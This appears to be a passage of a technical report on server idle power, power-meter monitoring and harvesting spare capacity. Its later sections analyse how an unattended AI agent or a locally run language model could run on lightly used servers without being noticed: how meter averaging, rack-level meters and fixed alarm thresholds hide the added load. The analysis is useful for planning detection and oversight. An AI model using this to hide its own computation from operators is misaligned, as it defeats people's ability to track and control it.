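| 10 percent | 55 percent | 18 percent | 19 percent | 53 percent |
| 20 percent | 60 percent | 33 percent | 28 percent | 71 percent |
| 30 percent | 65 percent | 46 percent | 37 percent | 81 percent |
| 50 percent | 75 percent | 67 percent | 55 percent | 91 percent |

In *Power Provisioning for a Warehouse-sized Computer*, Fan, Weber and Barroso used six months of records from Google's machines to estimate each server's power from its CPU utilization, then repeated the calculation with idle power set to 10 percent of the maximum. Energy use fell by 35 to 40 percent for three large, well-tuned services, and by more than half for an actual data center running mixed workloads, some of them light. These savings are simulated, since nobody could buy such servers, but they show how much of Google's electricity went to idle power even though its machines were rarely idle.

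Laptops already saved power by going to sleep when idle. Barroso and Hölzle argued that this would not work for servers, because small background tasks keep interrupting their idle periods and waking up takes too long. Reading from a disk that has stopped spinning, for instance, takes about 1,000 times as long as an ordinary read. They wanted components that could draw less power by running more slowly instead of sleeping. Their objection to sleep applies less to a comatose server in a company data center, because its owner can switch it off.

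### Which components keep drawing power?

In 2007, the processor's power use already followed its workload more closely than that of any other part of a server. When there is little work, a processor can lower its clock speed and voltage and still run programs, a technique called dynamic voltage and frequency scaling. According to Barroso and Hölzle, processors could drop to less than a third of their peak power at very low activity. Memory power varied by less than 50 percent of its peak, disk drive power by 25 percent and network switch power by 15 percent. Fan and colleagues measured a variation of under 2 percent in Ethernet switches.

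Fan and colleagues also list the peak power of each component in a typical server of the time: 80 watts for two processors, 36 for memory, 12 for a disk, 25 for the motherboard and 10 for a fan. These add up to 163 watts. The list also includes 50 watts for add-on cards, which a server may not have.

We can estimate idle power by combining these figures with the ranges above. Suppose the processors fall to 30 percent of their peak, the memory to 50 percent and the disk to 75 percent, while the motherboard and fan stay constant. The server then idles at 24 + 18 + 9 + 35, or 86 watts, which is 53 percent of its peak. Even if the processors drew nothing when idle, the server would still draw 62 watts, or 38 percent of its peak, so a better processor alone could not have made its power use proportional to its load.

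A cooling fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so a fan at half speed uses an eighth of its full power. Slowing fans down therefore saves a lot of power when servers are cool, but one hot server can force shared fans to speed up for all the others.

In *Delivering Energy Proportionality with Non Energy-Proportional Systems*, Tolia, Wang and colleagues at HP Labs tried to get around the limits of individual components by managing a group of servers together. They used an enclosure of 16 servers that shared power supplies, fans and switches. They ran 64 virtual machines on the servers and varied their load from zero to the maximum.

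With no power saving, the enclosure drew 3,406 watts at zero load, or 71 percent of its full power. Letting the processors slow down reduced this to 2,670 watts. When software also moved the virtual machines onto as few servers as possible and switched off the rest, the enclosure drew 737 watts, or 15 percent of full power. The draw did not reach zero because one server had to stay on for the virtual machines, the shared switches and power supplies kept drawing power, and the switched-off servers each kept a small management processor running.

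An ordinary company would probably save less with this method. Tolia and colleagues gave each virtual machine only 128 megabytes of memory so that many could fit on one server, but memory often limits how many a real host can run. A company also needs to keep spare hosts on in case another fails. Still, the experiment shows that the power use of a group of servers can be much more proportional to its load than that of any single server in the group.

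### The SPECpower benchmark

Most evidence about how much power individual servers draw comes from SPECpower, a benchmark that the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) released in 2007. According to SPEC, the test measures the entire server's power draw while the server processes transactions written in Java. *16 Years of SPEC Power* (Tröpgen, Schöne and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The tester first finds the highest rate at which the server can process transactions, then runs it at 100 percent of that rate, 90 percent, and so on down to 10 percent. In a final period, called active idle, the server is ready to work but receives no transactions.

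The overall score is the sum of the transaction rates at all these levels divided by the sum of the power readings, including the one at idle. Tröpgen and colleagues measure proportionality by relative efficiency, which is efficiency at a given load divided by efficiency at full load. A perfectly proportional server has a relative efficiency of 1 at every load.

SPEC's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise ProLiant Compute DL360 Gen12* (2025) gives the readings for a recent server that its manufacturer tested. The last column is calculated from those readings and assumes the server ran at exactly the intended loads.

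| Load | Power | Share of full power | Relative efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 221 watts | 27 percent | none |
| 10 percent | 249 watts | 31 percent | 0.32 |
| 20 percent | 279 watts | 35 percent | 0.58 |
| 30 percent | 319 watts | 40 percent | 0.76 |
| 50 percent | 391 watts | 48 percent | 1.03 |
| 60 percent | 439 watts | 54 percent | 1.10 |
| 100 percent | 807 watts | 100 percent | 1.00 |

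This server is most efficient at about 60 percent load, whereas the typical server of 2007 was most efficient at full load. From 50 percent load upward, it is at least as efficient as at full load. At the 10 to 20 percent load typical of company servers, however, it does only a third to just over half as much work per unit of electricity. Raising its load from 10 to 20 percent takes an extra 30 watts, compared with 112 watts for going from 90 to 100 percent.

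Tröpgen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in hundreds of results. Early servers were consistently less efficient at partial load, but Intel servers from 2012 onward were, on average, slightly more efficient at 70 to 90 percent load than at full load. That advantage largely disappeared from 2017. They think the advantage arose partly because processors used inefficiently high clock speeds at full load, which made partial load look good by comparison. They summarize relative efficiency only for loads of 60 to 90 percent, so a company can't infer much about servers at 10 percent load from the improvement they found.

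The overall score has the same weakness. In the Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) result, the 10 percent load level contributes less than 2 percent of the work in the score and about 5 percent of the power. A manufacturer can raise the score a lot by improving efficiency at medium and high loads, even if the server is no more efficient at the low loads where many companies will use it.

Manufacturers also choose which servers to submit and how to equip them. *Comparing datasets of volume servers to illuminate their energy use* reports that typical American servers drew significantly more power when idle than those in SPEC's data, which had atypical configurations. A company's servers may therefore draw more power than benchmark results suggest, especially when idle.

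### Did idle power keep falling?

Idle power fell sharply as a share of full power for about a decade after 2006, but has probably risen since. In the results that Tröpgen and colleagues analyzed, servers released in 2006 idled at an average of 70.1 percent of full power. The average fell to 15.7 percent for servers from 2017, then rose to 25.7 percent for those from 2024. The HPE server of 2025 idles at 27 percent.

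A few unusually good servers could have pulled the average down to its 2017 low, because manufacturers submitted only about 15 results a year between 2013 and 2017, compared with an average of 44 over the whole period. During the later rise, Intel servers became worse while AMD servers improved slightly. Both companies' processors appeared among the servers with high idle power and among those with low idle power.

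Tröpgen and colleagues looked for the cause of the rise but found no clear one. They suspect that shared parts of the processor, such as caches and the connections between cores, now account for more of its power use. A processor can shut these parts down when every core is idle, but doing so may have become harder. An operating system often runs the same small background tasks on each core, so a processor with more cores has more tasks that can wake it.

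To see how well servers use these deeper sleep states, the researchers extended the line between the 20 and 10 percent power readings down to zero load. They then divided the result by the idle power the tester had measured:

idle quotient = (2 × P₁₀ − P₂₀) / P_idle

A quotient of 1 means that idling saves no more power than expected from the fall in load. For the HPE server, the quotient is (2 × 249 − 279) / 221, or 0.99, so it seems to save nothing extra when completely idle. In the larger dataset, the average quotient rose over the years, but recent servers varied widely.

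On a server with a high quotient, even a tiny workload might noticeably increase power draw because it stops the processor from sleeping deeply. If a server idles at 80 watts and has a quotient of 1.5, the same line would put it at 120 watts just above zero load. A small program that ran constantly could then increase its draw by up to about 40 watts while using almost none of its capacity. The increase would be easiest to notice on an otherwise idle server.

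A newer server can idle at a smaller share of its full-load power than an older one and still draw more watts, because full-load power has risen. For example, a server that draws 200 watts at full load and idles at 70 percent of that uses 140 watts when idle, while a newer one that draws 600 watts at full load and idles at 25 percent uses 150. Tröpgen and colleagues found that full-load power averaged 119 watts per processor for servers up to 2010 and 303 watts for servers since 2022.

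*Energy Efficiency of Servers* (Coroamă, Dumbravă and colleagues, 2025) examined power in watts, using results from a related test, SERT, for servers from 2015 to 2023. Between 2017 and 2022, maximum power almost doubled for servers with one processor and rose by a factor of 1.8 for servers with two, while idle power stayed comparatively stable. A server's year explained less than 1 percent of the variation in idle power among one-processor machines and about 5 percent among two-processor machines. A buyer could therefore learn much more about a server's idle power from its model's test results than from its age.

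The two datasets are not fully consistent. If idle power rose from 15.7 to 25.7 percent of a growing maximum, idle watts should have risen noticeably, but Coroamă and colleagues found little change. The tests cover different servers, which may explain the difference. Neither dataset suggests that idle power has kept falling since 2017.

The Green Grid, an industry group, also expected idle power to stay flat or get slightly worse, and used this to argue against legal limits on it. The group said limits would keep high-performance servers off the market, so data centers would need more of the smaller ones and could use over 30 percent more energy. The group has an interest in avoiding regulation, but its argument is reasonable if companies fill the larger servers. A large server that runs one small application draws more idle power than a smaller one, with no offsetting savings.

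Efficiency and idle power can diverge widely in SPEC's results. The best overall score in 2007 was 698 transactions per second per watt, and the HPE server scored 19,190, about 27 times as much. A company gets most of that benefit only if it gives the new server far more work than it gave the old one.

### Power-saving settings and Berkeley Lab's assumptions

A server's settings can affect its idle power more than its age does. According to Uptime Institute, a server set for maximum performance idles at 60 to 80 percent of full power, compared with 20 to 40 percent if all power-saving functions are on. Depending on its settings, the same machine could therefore idle like a server from 2006 or one from 2024.

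Many operators avoid power saving because a processor needs time to speed up or wake. Uptime Institute puts this delay at about 20 to 80 microseconds and reports that the loss of performance rarely exceeds 6 percent. An 80-microsecond delay adds less than 1 percent to a request that takes 10 milliseconds. Such a delay can be unacceptable in financial trading, but few users of a payroll system would notice it. Operators also weigh the small saving on electricity against the cost of breaking a service contract, which can be hundreds of thousands of dollars.

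Smith and colleagues at Berkeley Lab assume that conventional servers idle at 30 percent of maximum power from 2026 onward. In their earlier model, this share kept falling slowly as power management improved, but they now use 30 percent as the minimum. They use the same straight-line formula as above, so doubling a server's utilization from 10 to 20 percent raises its power draw from 37 to 44 percent of maximum, an increase of 19 percent.

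These values are higher than the 31 and 35 percent measured on the HPE server, but they may be realistic for the country as a whole, because typical servers seem to idle at higher power than the ones manufacturers submit to SPEC, and many operators turn power saving off.

Based on measurements at Brookhaven National Laboratory, Smith and colleagues assume that an idle AI server draws 20 percent of its rated power. Rated power is the maximum in the manufacturer's specifications, which a server may never reach. In Google's study, a server rated at 251 watts drew at most 145 watts, so 20 percent of its rating would have been 35 percent of its actual peak.

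Industry experts told the Berkeley Lab team that idle power could be as high as 50 percent of rated power in commercial AI data centers, where operators keep servers ready to answer quickly. A hardware designer at a large chip company supported the 20 percent figure, but did not confirm that it would hold after customers changed the settings. Smith and colleagues therefore also calculated a case with 30 percent idle power and higher utilization for servers that answer users' requests. That case raises their estimate of American data centers' electricity use in 2030 from 649 to 782 billion kilowatt-hours.

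### The yearly cost of an idle server

A server that draws 400 watts at full load and 200 watts when idle uses 1,752 kilowatt-hours if it sits idle for a year (200 watts × 8,760 hours). Data centers also need electricity for cooling and power conversion. Smith and colleagues put this at an average of 0.45 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour of computing in 2024, which brings the total to about 2,540 kilowatt-hours.

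Uptime Institute uses electricity prices of $70 and $150 per megawatt-hour in one of its examples. At those prices, the idle server costs about $180 to $380 a year to power, or $110 to $230 if idle power is 30 percent of maximum. A department might not bother to investigate one forgotten server for that amount, but a thousand of them would cost several hundred thousand dollars over a year or two.

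Adding work to a server that is already running takes much less electricity than giving that work its own server. In the straight-line model, going from 10 to 20 percent utilization adds 20 watts, or roughly $18 to $38 a year including the building's overhead. The same job on its own 400-watt server would take 220 watts, eleven times as much. This is why consolidation saves so much electricity, and why an unwanted program on a running server is unlikely to stand out on the bill.

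### Would a power meter reveal extra work?

The result for a single server depends on the shape of its power curve. Zheng and Bohacek of Cloudamize fitted a curve to SPECpower results for Intel Xeon processors released after 2012:

E(u) = 0.33 + 0.67 × (0.36u + 0.64u²)

*E* is power draw as a share of the maximum. For a server with a maximum draw of 400 watts, the curve gives 143 watts at 10 percent utilization and 158 watts at 20 percent. This 15-watt increase is smaller than the 20 watts given by the straight-line model with idle power at half the maximum. If power were perfectly proportional to utilization, the server's draw would rise from 40 to 80 watts.

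Fan and colleagues fitted a different curve to one type of Google server:

P(u) = P_idle + (P_max − P_idle) × (2u − u^1.4)

This curve is steepest at low utilization. With idle power at 200 watts, it gives an increase of 27 watts. In *A Measurement-based Analysis of the Energy Consumption of Data Center Servers*, Arjona, Chatzipapas and colleagues (2014) tested three servers at fixed clock speeds and found a similar shape, with each additional unit of work taking less extra power than the one before. In SPECpower tests, servers can raise their clock speed as the load grows, and higher speeds take disproportionately more power. This probably helps explain why Zheng and Bohacek's curve is flat at low load and steep at high load.

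| 400-watt server | At 10 percent | At 20 percent | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line, idle at 70 percent (power saving off) | 292 watts | 304 watts | 12 watts, 4 percent |
| Straight line, idle at 50 percent | 220 watts | 240 watts | 20 watts, 9 percent |
| Google curve, idle at 50 percent | 232 watts | 259 watts | 27 watts, 12 percent |
| Cloudamize curve | 143 watts | 158 watts | 15 watts, 10 percent |
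| HPE server of 2025, scaled to 400 watts | 123 watts | 138 watts | 15 watts, 12 percent |
| Straight line, idle at 30 percent | 148 watts | 176 watts | 28 watts, 19 percent |
| Perfectly proportional | 40 watts | 80 watts | 40 watts, 100 percent |

When a server's power draw is more proportional to its load, extra work shows up more clearly on a power meter. On a perfectly proportional server, doubling the load would double the reading. Servers have become more proportional, but extra work still raises the reading less than their lower idle power alone would suggest. The HPE server idles at 27 percent of its maximum power, yet doubling a light load raises its reading by only 12 percent because its power curve is fairly flat in that range.

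A good meter can easily detect a change of 15 or 20 watts. The one in the HPE test had an uncertainty of 0.3 percent at these loads, or less than 1 watt. It is harder to tell an extra workload from the server's normal variation. In the straight-line model with idle power at 200 watts, a server that moves between 5 and 30 percent utilization during the day draws between 210 and 260 watts, so a single reading of 240 watts doesn't show whether an extra workload is running.

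Daily averages are more useful. If the same server's daily utilization normally averages 8 to 12 percent, it draws an average of 216 to 224 watts. A program that keeps it 10 percentage points busier all day would raise that average to 236 to 244 watts, clearly above the usual range. Someone would still have to compare the readings and rule out ordinary causes, such as more customers or a new software version.

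A server can also draw more power when it gets hotter, even if its workload stays the same, because its fans speed up. Tolia and colleagues estimate that fans use 10 to 25 percent of a server's power. If they use 22 of the server's 220 watts, running them 24 percent faster adds about 20 watts, as much as the extra workload. A warm afternoon or a blocked air vent could cause this increase.

Measuring the processor separately would remove some of this noise. Many processors have built-in energy meters, which *Towards Energy-Proportional Computing Using Subsystem-Level Power Management* (2015) used to find the most and least proportional parts of a server. If a server's processors draw 30 watts when idle and 150 at full load, going from 10 to 20 percent utilization raises their power from 42 to 54 watts, or 29 percent. The same 12-watt increase would be much harder to notice in a reading for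 the whole server.

### Meters for racks and rooms

Many servers can share one meter, and an extra workload on a single machine quickly disappears in the total. Fan and colleagues grouped Google's machines into racks of 40, power distribution units of about 800 and clusters of about 5,000. A power distribution unit is a large electrical cabinet that supplies many racks. If all of the machines were 400-watt servers at 10 percent utilization, with idle power at 200 watts, one extra workload of 20 watts would have the following effect:

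| Meter covers | Normal reading | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| One server | 220 watts | 9 percent |
| Rack of 40 | 8.8 kilowatts | 0.2 percent |
| Power distribution unit with 800 servers | 176 kilowatts | 0.01 percent |
| Room with 5,000 servers | 1.1 megawatts | 0.002 percent |

Normal variation in power draw is far larger than the draw of the extra workload. Over six months, the power of Google's search racks ranged from 45 to 98 percent of their peak. In the data center with mixed workloads, the total ranged only from 52 to 72 percent, because the machines did not all peak at the same time. For 5,000 servers of 400 watts each, that range is 400 kilowatts, or 20,000 times the draw of the extra workload.

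If servers drew power in exact proportion to their utilization, an extra workload would be easier to detect from a rack's power draw but not from a room's. The rack would normally draw 1.6 kilowatts, and one extra workload would add 2.5 percent. The room's draw would still rise by only 0.02 percent. A room meter could, however, detect a program that had spread to many machines. If the program raised utilization from 10 to 20 percent on every server, the room's draw would rise by 9 percent, even with today's high idle power.

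An operator can also compare the power a group of servers draws with the power it is predicted to draw. Google's predictions from CPU utilization were within 1 percent of the measured power for groups of a few hundred servers, after it allowed for switches and other equipment on the same circuit. The comparison could reveal work that someone had hidden from the operating system's counters, but only on a large scale. For 800 servers drawing 220 watts each, a 1 percent error is 1,760 watts, which equals the draw of 88 extra workloads at 20 watts each. The comparison would not reveal an ordinary extra program, because the program would raise the CPU readings and therefore the predicted power.

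All of this requires software to collect the readings, which most data centers still lacked in 2023. According to Uptime Institute, such software will probably store averages over 15 or 60 minutes. A program that adds 20 watts for five minutes each hour would raise an hourly average by less than 2 watts, even on a meter that covers just one server.

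## How much extra work can a lightly used server take before its main service slows?

In experiments at Google and Microsoft, adding work to lightly loaded servers raised their use to about 65 to 90 percent of capacity, and their existing services stayed fast enough. This required software that constantly monitored each server and limited the added work. Without such software, added work could make a service almost 30 times slower, even on a server that was 80 percent idle. Users notice an extra program only if it slows something they use, so these experiments also help show how much a program could do before anyone complained.

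Raising utilization from 10 to 20 percent lengthens the mean response time by only about an eighth, according to the simple queueing formula. But the formula covers only the wait for a processor, and programs on one server share many other resources.

### What programs on one server share

A request that arrives while another program occupies its core has to wait for the operating system to switch programs. *Heracles* (Lo, Cheng and colleagues, 2015) reports that this wait can last tens of milliseconds. Two threads running at once on a single core also slow each other down.

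All cores of a processor share its largest cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data. A program that works through a lot of data pushes the service's data out of the cache, so the service has to fetch it from main memory. The cores also share memory bandwidth, the amount of data they can read from main memory per second. If one program uses all of it, the other programs have to wait for their data.

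Processors raise their clock speed when they have power to spare, so a program that draws a lot of power can slow cores it never uses. A backup can also delay a database that reads from the same disk, and a large upload can delay replies sent over the same network connection.

Lo and colleagues at Stanford and Google measured most of these effects on Google's servers. They ran a service alongside a program that exhausted one shared resource, then compared the service's slowest responses with its response-time limit. The limit was tens of milliseconds for 99 percent of web search requests, and a few hundred microseconds for a key-value store, which keeps data in memory and returns single items on request. The table gives response times as a percentage of the limit, so anything above 100 is too slow. Load is the request rate as a share of the service's maximum.

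| Added program | Search, 10 percent load | Search, 50 percent load | Key-value store, 10 percent load | Key-value store, 50 percent load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fills half of the shared cache | 106 | 116 | 148 | 138 |
| Uses all the memory bandwidth it can | over 300 | over 300 | over 300 | over 300 |
| Draws as much processor power as it can | 124 | 114 | 277 | 224 |
| Fills the outgoing network connection | 35 | 38 | 28 | over 300 |
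| Low-priority image-labeling job | 165 | over 300 | 232 | over 300 |

Competition for memory bandwidth caused the largest slowdowns. The key-value store slowed badly even though it needs only 20 percent of the server's memory bandwidth at full load.

These tests were severe. In the cache, memory and power tests, the service had just enough cores to meet its limit and the added program had the rest, which was most of the processor at 10 percent load. Values slightly above 100 therefore mean little, and an added program running on only one or two cores would have done less harm.

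The image-labeling job is closer to what an administrator might try. Lo and colleagues ran it in its own container and gave it low priority in Linux. Search still exceeded its limit at every load they tested, starting at 5 percent.

### Google's Heracles

Lo and colleagues noticed that interference usually stays small until a shared resource is nearly exhausted, then grows quickly. Their system, Heracles, is designed to keep every resource below that point. It gives the service and the added work separate cores and separate parts of the cache. It also caps the added work's outgoing traffic and slows its cores when the service needs the power.

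Processors at the time could not limit one program's memory bandwidth, so Heracles takes cores away from the added work when total memory traffic reaches 90 percent of the maximum. Every 15 seconds it checks the main service and stops the added work completely if responses are too slow or its load exceeds 85 percent.

Heracles ran for 12 hours on a few dozen search servers while their load varied between 20 and 90 percent. Effective utilization averaged 90 percent, and search stayed within its response-time limit. Unlike CPU utilization, effective utilization adds up how much each program gets done. If search handles 40 percent of its maximum request rate and a batch job runs at half its normal speed, effective utilization is 90 percent.

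A service can slow down and still stay within the limit, and Google had decided in advance that such slowdowns were acceptable. In tests on single servers at low load, the slowest searches went from about 60 to 80 percent of the limit. The key-value store's slowest responses went from about 20 to at least 60 percent, at least tripling the time they took.

### Microsoft's PerfIso

*PerfIso* (Iorgulescu, Azimi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that Microsoft had used for nearly three years on more than 90,000 servers for its Bing search engine. The test server had 24 physical cores with two threads each, or 48 logical cores. At an average load of 2,000 queries per second, the processor was 80 percent idle and 99 percent of queries took no more than 12 milliseconds.

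They then added a program that only did arithmetic. With 24 threads, it raised the 12-millisecond figure to 15 milliseconds. With 48, it raised the figure to 349 milliseconds, and more than a tenth of the queries timed out.

A program with 24 threads caused delays for Bing even though about 38 logical cores were idle on average, more than enough to run it. The delays occurred because Bing's work arrives in bursts. Up to 15 search threads can become ready to run within 5 microseconds, and any thread that doesn't find a free core has to wait.

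With the 48-thread program limited to 5 percent of total CPU time, search was still too slow and dropped some queries. Such a limit controls how long a program runs, but the program can still occupy many cores when a query arrives. Restricting the program to 8 particular logical cores kept search fast enough, even though the program could then use up to 17 percent of the machine.

PerfIso always keeps 8 logical cores free by adjusting how many the added work can use. If search uses 10 cores, the added work gets 30, which drops to 24 if search suddenly needs 16. PerfIso also gives the added work separate disks and low network priority, and stops it if memory runs very low. With these protections, average CPU utilization rose from 21 to 66 percent, and the 99th percentile of response times stayed within about 1 millisecond of normal.

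Search engines are unusually sensitive to interference because each query goes to many servers and the slowest one determines the response time. If 1 percent of responses from each server are slow, the share of queries that wait for at least one slow response from *n* servers is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If interference independently slows 1 percent of each server's responses, and a request must wait for every server it uses, the interference delays 20 percent of requests that use 22 servers and 63 percent of those that use 100. A typical company application sends each request to one or a few servers, so the same interference would delay far fewer of its users.

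### Idle cores that are free for milliseconds

A cloud provider that wants to use its customers' idle cores can't see how quickly their applications are responding. *SmartHarvest* (Wang, Arya and colleagues, 2021) therefore describes a method for Microsoft's Azure cloud that uses only the number of busy cores. The method checks that number every 50 microseconds, predicts the most cores the customer will need in the next 25 milliseconds, and gives the rest to a low-priority virtual machine.

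In tests, a search service in a 10-core virtual machine used 1.3 cores on average, but its peak use within each 25-millisecond period averaged 7 cores. A monitoring screen would show 13 percent utilization, even though the machine briefly needed about 70 percent of its cores many times a second.

In tests of four services, between 7.7 and 8.7 of the 10 cores were idle on average. SmartHarvest could use only 1.5 to 3.5 of them for other work without raising the 99th percentile of response times by more than 10 percent. A simpler rule, which reserved as many cores as the service had needed in the previous 25 milliseconds, raised the 99th percentile by more than 50 percent for two of the services.

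Cores that no customer has rented are an easier source of spare capacity for Azure. *Providing SLOs for Resource-Harvesting VMs in Cloud Platforms* (Ambati, Goiri and colleagues) proposed virtual machines that grow and shrink with this unrented capacity. However, *Unlocking unallocated cloud capacity for long, uninterruptible workloads* (Agarwal, Noghabi and colleagues) found that these changes in size severely slow long jobs that are hard to pause or move.

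A more recent system uses more of the short gaps because it can reassign cores in 30 microseconds. Hall, Sarma and colleagues (2026), in *Harvesting Spare CPU Resources in Container Systems*, tested it with three services, including the MySQL database, each in a container with 8 cores. The system used up to 75 percent of the unused cores and kept the 99th percentile of response times within 4 percent of normal. At the highest loads, however, it sometimes gained as little as 0.2 cores, and it needs a dedicated monitoring core.

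Hall and colleagues also tried Linux's ordinary container limits on a program that used all the CPU time it could get. When they gave the program a one-ninth share of CPU time, MySQL's 99th-percentile latency rose by 250 percent. Also capping the program at half the cores' time reduced the increase to 19 percent.

The study also found that network interrupts cause delay, because they make a core stop its current task to handle incoming data. Interrupts on a service's cores raised its 99th-percentile latency by 21 to 33 percent. A program that does little computing could therefore still slow a service down if it exchanges many small messages.

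| Study | Main services | Extra use of capacity | Slowest responses with protection | Slowest responses with less protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lo and colleagues | Google search on a small cluster | To 90 percent effective utilization | Within the limit | Over the limit even at 5 percent load |
| Iorgulescu and colleagues | Bing search | From 21 to 66 percent CPU utilization | About 1 millisecond slower at most | From 12 to about 350 milliseconds |
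| Wang and colleagues | Four services with 10 cores each | 1.5 to 3.5 cores | Up to 10 percent slower | Over 50 percent slower for two services |
| Hall and colleagues | Three services with 8 cores each | Up to 75 percent of unused cores | Up to 4 percent slower | Up to 250 percent slower for MySQL |

Wang et al. and Hall et al. switched off hyperthreading and automatic clock-speed changes to get consistent results. This also removed two kinds of interference that many company servers would have.

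### How much could an unprotected program use?

All of these systems carefully isolate the added work, so their results are an upper bound for a program run without isolation. If such a program took every core it could get, it would slow a busy service long before the server reached 66 or 90 percent utilization.

Many programs don't use every core, though. On Bing's server, search stayed fast enough even when another program fully used 8 of the 48 logical cores, and search is far more demanding than most company software. Users of a payroll system wouldn't notice if a page took 303 milliseconds instead of 300. So a typical company server at 10 percent utilization could probably run a program that keeps a few cores busy without anyone complaining, as long as the program doesn't use up the memory, disk or network.

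The experiments support this only indirectly, because they measured search engines, key-value stores and similar services under steady, fairly heavy traffic. An old business application that already responds slowly might react differently, particularly if the extra program uses the same disk.

### AI agents that call a remote model

An AI agent uses a language model to decide what to do next and carries out its decisions with tools, such as programs that search files or run code. If the model runs in another company's data center, the local server only has to exchange text with the model and run the tools.

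*AgentCgroup* (2026) measured the memory and CPU use of agents working on open-source software projects. The agent software itself took about 185 megabytes of memory. Steps such as running tests and installing software temporarily raised this to between 500 megabytes and 2 gigabytes. While the model generated the next step, memory and CPU use stayed low and steady.

The processor load also comes in bursts. *AgentLens* (2026) found that two agent systems, MetaGPT and SWE-agent, each kept an average of about 1.3 cores busy during tool calls, based on CPU time divided by the length of the calls.

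Suppose an agent like this runs tools a fifth of the time on a server with 32 cores and 256 gigabytes of memory. It uses about 0.27 cores on average, or 0.8 percent of the server's processing capacity, and about 4 percent of that capacity during a tool call. Its peak memory use is below 1 percent of the total. Few users would notice this extra load on a server at 10 percent utilization, or even at 50.

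A single tool call can be much heavier than this average. If an agent compiles a large program with one thread per core, the load may be similar to that of the 48-thread program on Bing's server. Many agents on one server also add to the load, and *AgentCgroup* found that memory usually runs out before CPU capacity does. The agents may slow down too, because their speed depends on the local processor, memory and disk as well as on how quickly the remote model responds (*Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, 2026).

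### Models that run on the server itself

A language model that runs on a company's own server makes very different demands. It produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the processor has to read the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, from memory. They are far too large for the cache, so memory bandwidth sets an upper limit on speed:

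tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / bytes read per token

A model with 40 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 40 gigabytes. If a server with a memory bandwidth of 200 gigabytes per second has to read every parameter for each token, it can produce at most 5 tokens, or a few words, per second, no matter how many of its cores are idle.

The main service also needs some of the bandwidth. If it uses 40 gigabytes per second and total traffic has to stay below 90 percent of the maximum, as in Heracles, the model can use up to 140 gigabytes per second.

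| Data read per token | Maximum speed with all 200 gigabytes per second | Maximum speed with 140 gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 gigabytes | 50 tokens per second | 35 tokens per second |
| 10 gigabytes | 20 tokens per second | 14 tokens per second |
| 40 gigabytes | 5 tokens per second | 3.5 tokens per second |

Without a limit like the one in Heracles, the model would use all the bandwidth it could get. Its effect would then be much like that of Google's memory test program, which made the slowest searches take more than three times as long as allowed at every load up to 75 percent.

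A server could run out of memory bandwidth while its CPU utilization stayed low. If each core can read 20 gigabytes per second, ten cores can use all 200 gigabytes per second of the server's memory bandwidth. On a 64-core server, those ten cores would raise CPU utilization from 10 to only about 26 percent. Lo and colleagues saw a similar pattern with Heracles, which limited programs that needed a lot of memory bandwidth to a few cores, so CPU utilization stayed fairly low although memory traffic was high.

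The speed limit applies when a server writes one answer at a time. A server that writes several at once can read the parameters once for all of them, so its total output can be higher. It can process many tokens of a long prompt together in the same way. Both tasks depend more on computing speed, so idle cores help, but a model that uses all of those cores can delay the main service.

Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for each token. A 40-gigabyte model that reads 4 gigabytes per token could reach 50 tokens a second in the example above. It still needs 40 gigabytes of memory, because the next token may use different parameters.

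A server with a mostly idle processor may still have little free memory. Bing's test server had 80 percent of its processor idle, but search used about 110 of its 128 gigabytes of memory to store index data. The remaining 18 or so gigabytes would not hold a 40-gigabyte model. If the server read the model's parameters from a disk at 5 gigabytes per second, each token would take 8 seconds, and little disk bandwidth would be left for other work.

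Unused memory is also harder to lend out than unused processor time. Wang and colleagues decided against harvesting it because the system has to erase each block of memory before another virtual machine can use it, and getting memory back may require slow disk operations. Fuerst, Novaković and colleagues note in *Memory-Harvesting VMs in Cloud Platforms* that earlier work had focused on harvesting cores.

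Idle CPU capacity is therefore a poor measure of how much room a server has for AI. A server at 50 percent utilization with 100 gigabytes of free memory and plenty of unused bandwidth can run the 40-gigabyte model, while one at 5 percent with 20 gigabytes free can't. An agent that calls a remote model could run on either.

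## Does low utilization hide an extra workload from monitoring?

Low utilization hides an extra workload from alarms set at a fixed level, but it usually makes the workload easier to detect by comparing a server's current utilization with its past utilization. Many companies don't make that comparison, and some don't collect utilization readings in one place. Other evidence, such as the list of programs running on a server, is as useful at 5 percent utilization as at 90 percent.

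The argument that idle capacity hides extra work assumes that a lightly used server can run another program without slowing its main service, and that people investigate a server only when something slows down. If both assumptions are true, an unattended workload (a running program that nobody is responsible for or checks on) could stay on such a server for years. It might be a test program that someone forgot to stop, or an AI agent whose owner has left the company.

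### Slowdowns and investigations

A server with spare processor capacity can run many extra programs without slowing its main service, but the experiments on Microsoft's search servers showed that some programs still slow it. Low CPU utilization prevents complaints only if the extra program leaves enough cores, memory and disk capacity for the main service.

The way engineers design alarms gives some support to the premise about investigations. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter on how the company monitors its services, separates problems that should interrupt a person from less serious ones. The O'Reilly version advises that rules for alerting people should be simple and "represent a clear failure." An extra program that harms no service is not a clear failure, so a company that follows this advice would not alert anyone about it. The advice is sensible because people who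 get too many pointless alarms stop reading them.

An investigation can also start when someone reviews a weekly report, prepares a move to new hardware or looks for servers to switch off. A search for servers to switch off is more likely to reach a machine at 5 percent utilization than one at 60 percent, because the less-used machine is an obvious candidate for consolidation. Whoever decides its future then has to find out what runs on it.

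An extra program can hide a comatose server from a search based on utilization. Suppose a company looks for comatose servers by listing every machine below 5 percent utilization. An abandoned server at 1 percent would be on the list, but a forgotten program that adds 10 points would raise it to 11 percent, above the cutoff. The company could avoid this by also checking when anyone last used the server's output.

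Administrators may notice a slowdown without finding its cause. The Google chapter distinguishes between what is broken and why, and a complaint from a user is evidence only of what is broken. When a busy server slows down, its administrators may assume that the main service has more customers and buy a larger machine.

### Alarms at a fixed level

The simplest monitoring software sends an alert when a server's CPU utilization exceeds a level the operator has chosen, such as 80 percent. At that setting, a server that normally runs at 10 percent can take on extra work equal to 70 percent of its capacity without triggering an alert, while a server that normally runs at 70 percent can take on only 10 percent. If both have 64 cores, that is about 45 cores of extra work compared with 6.

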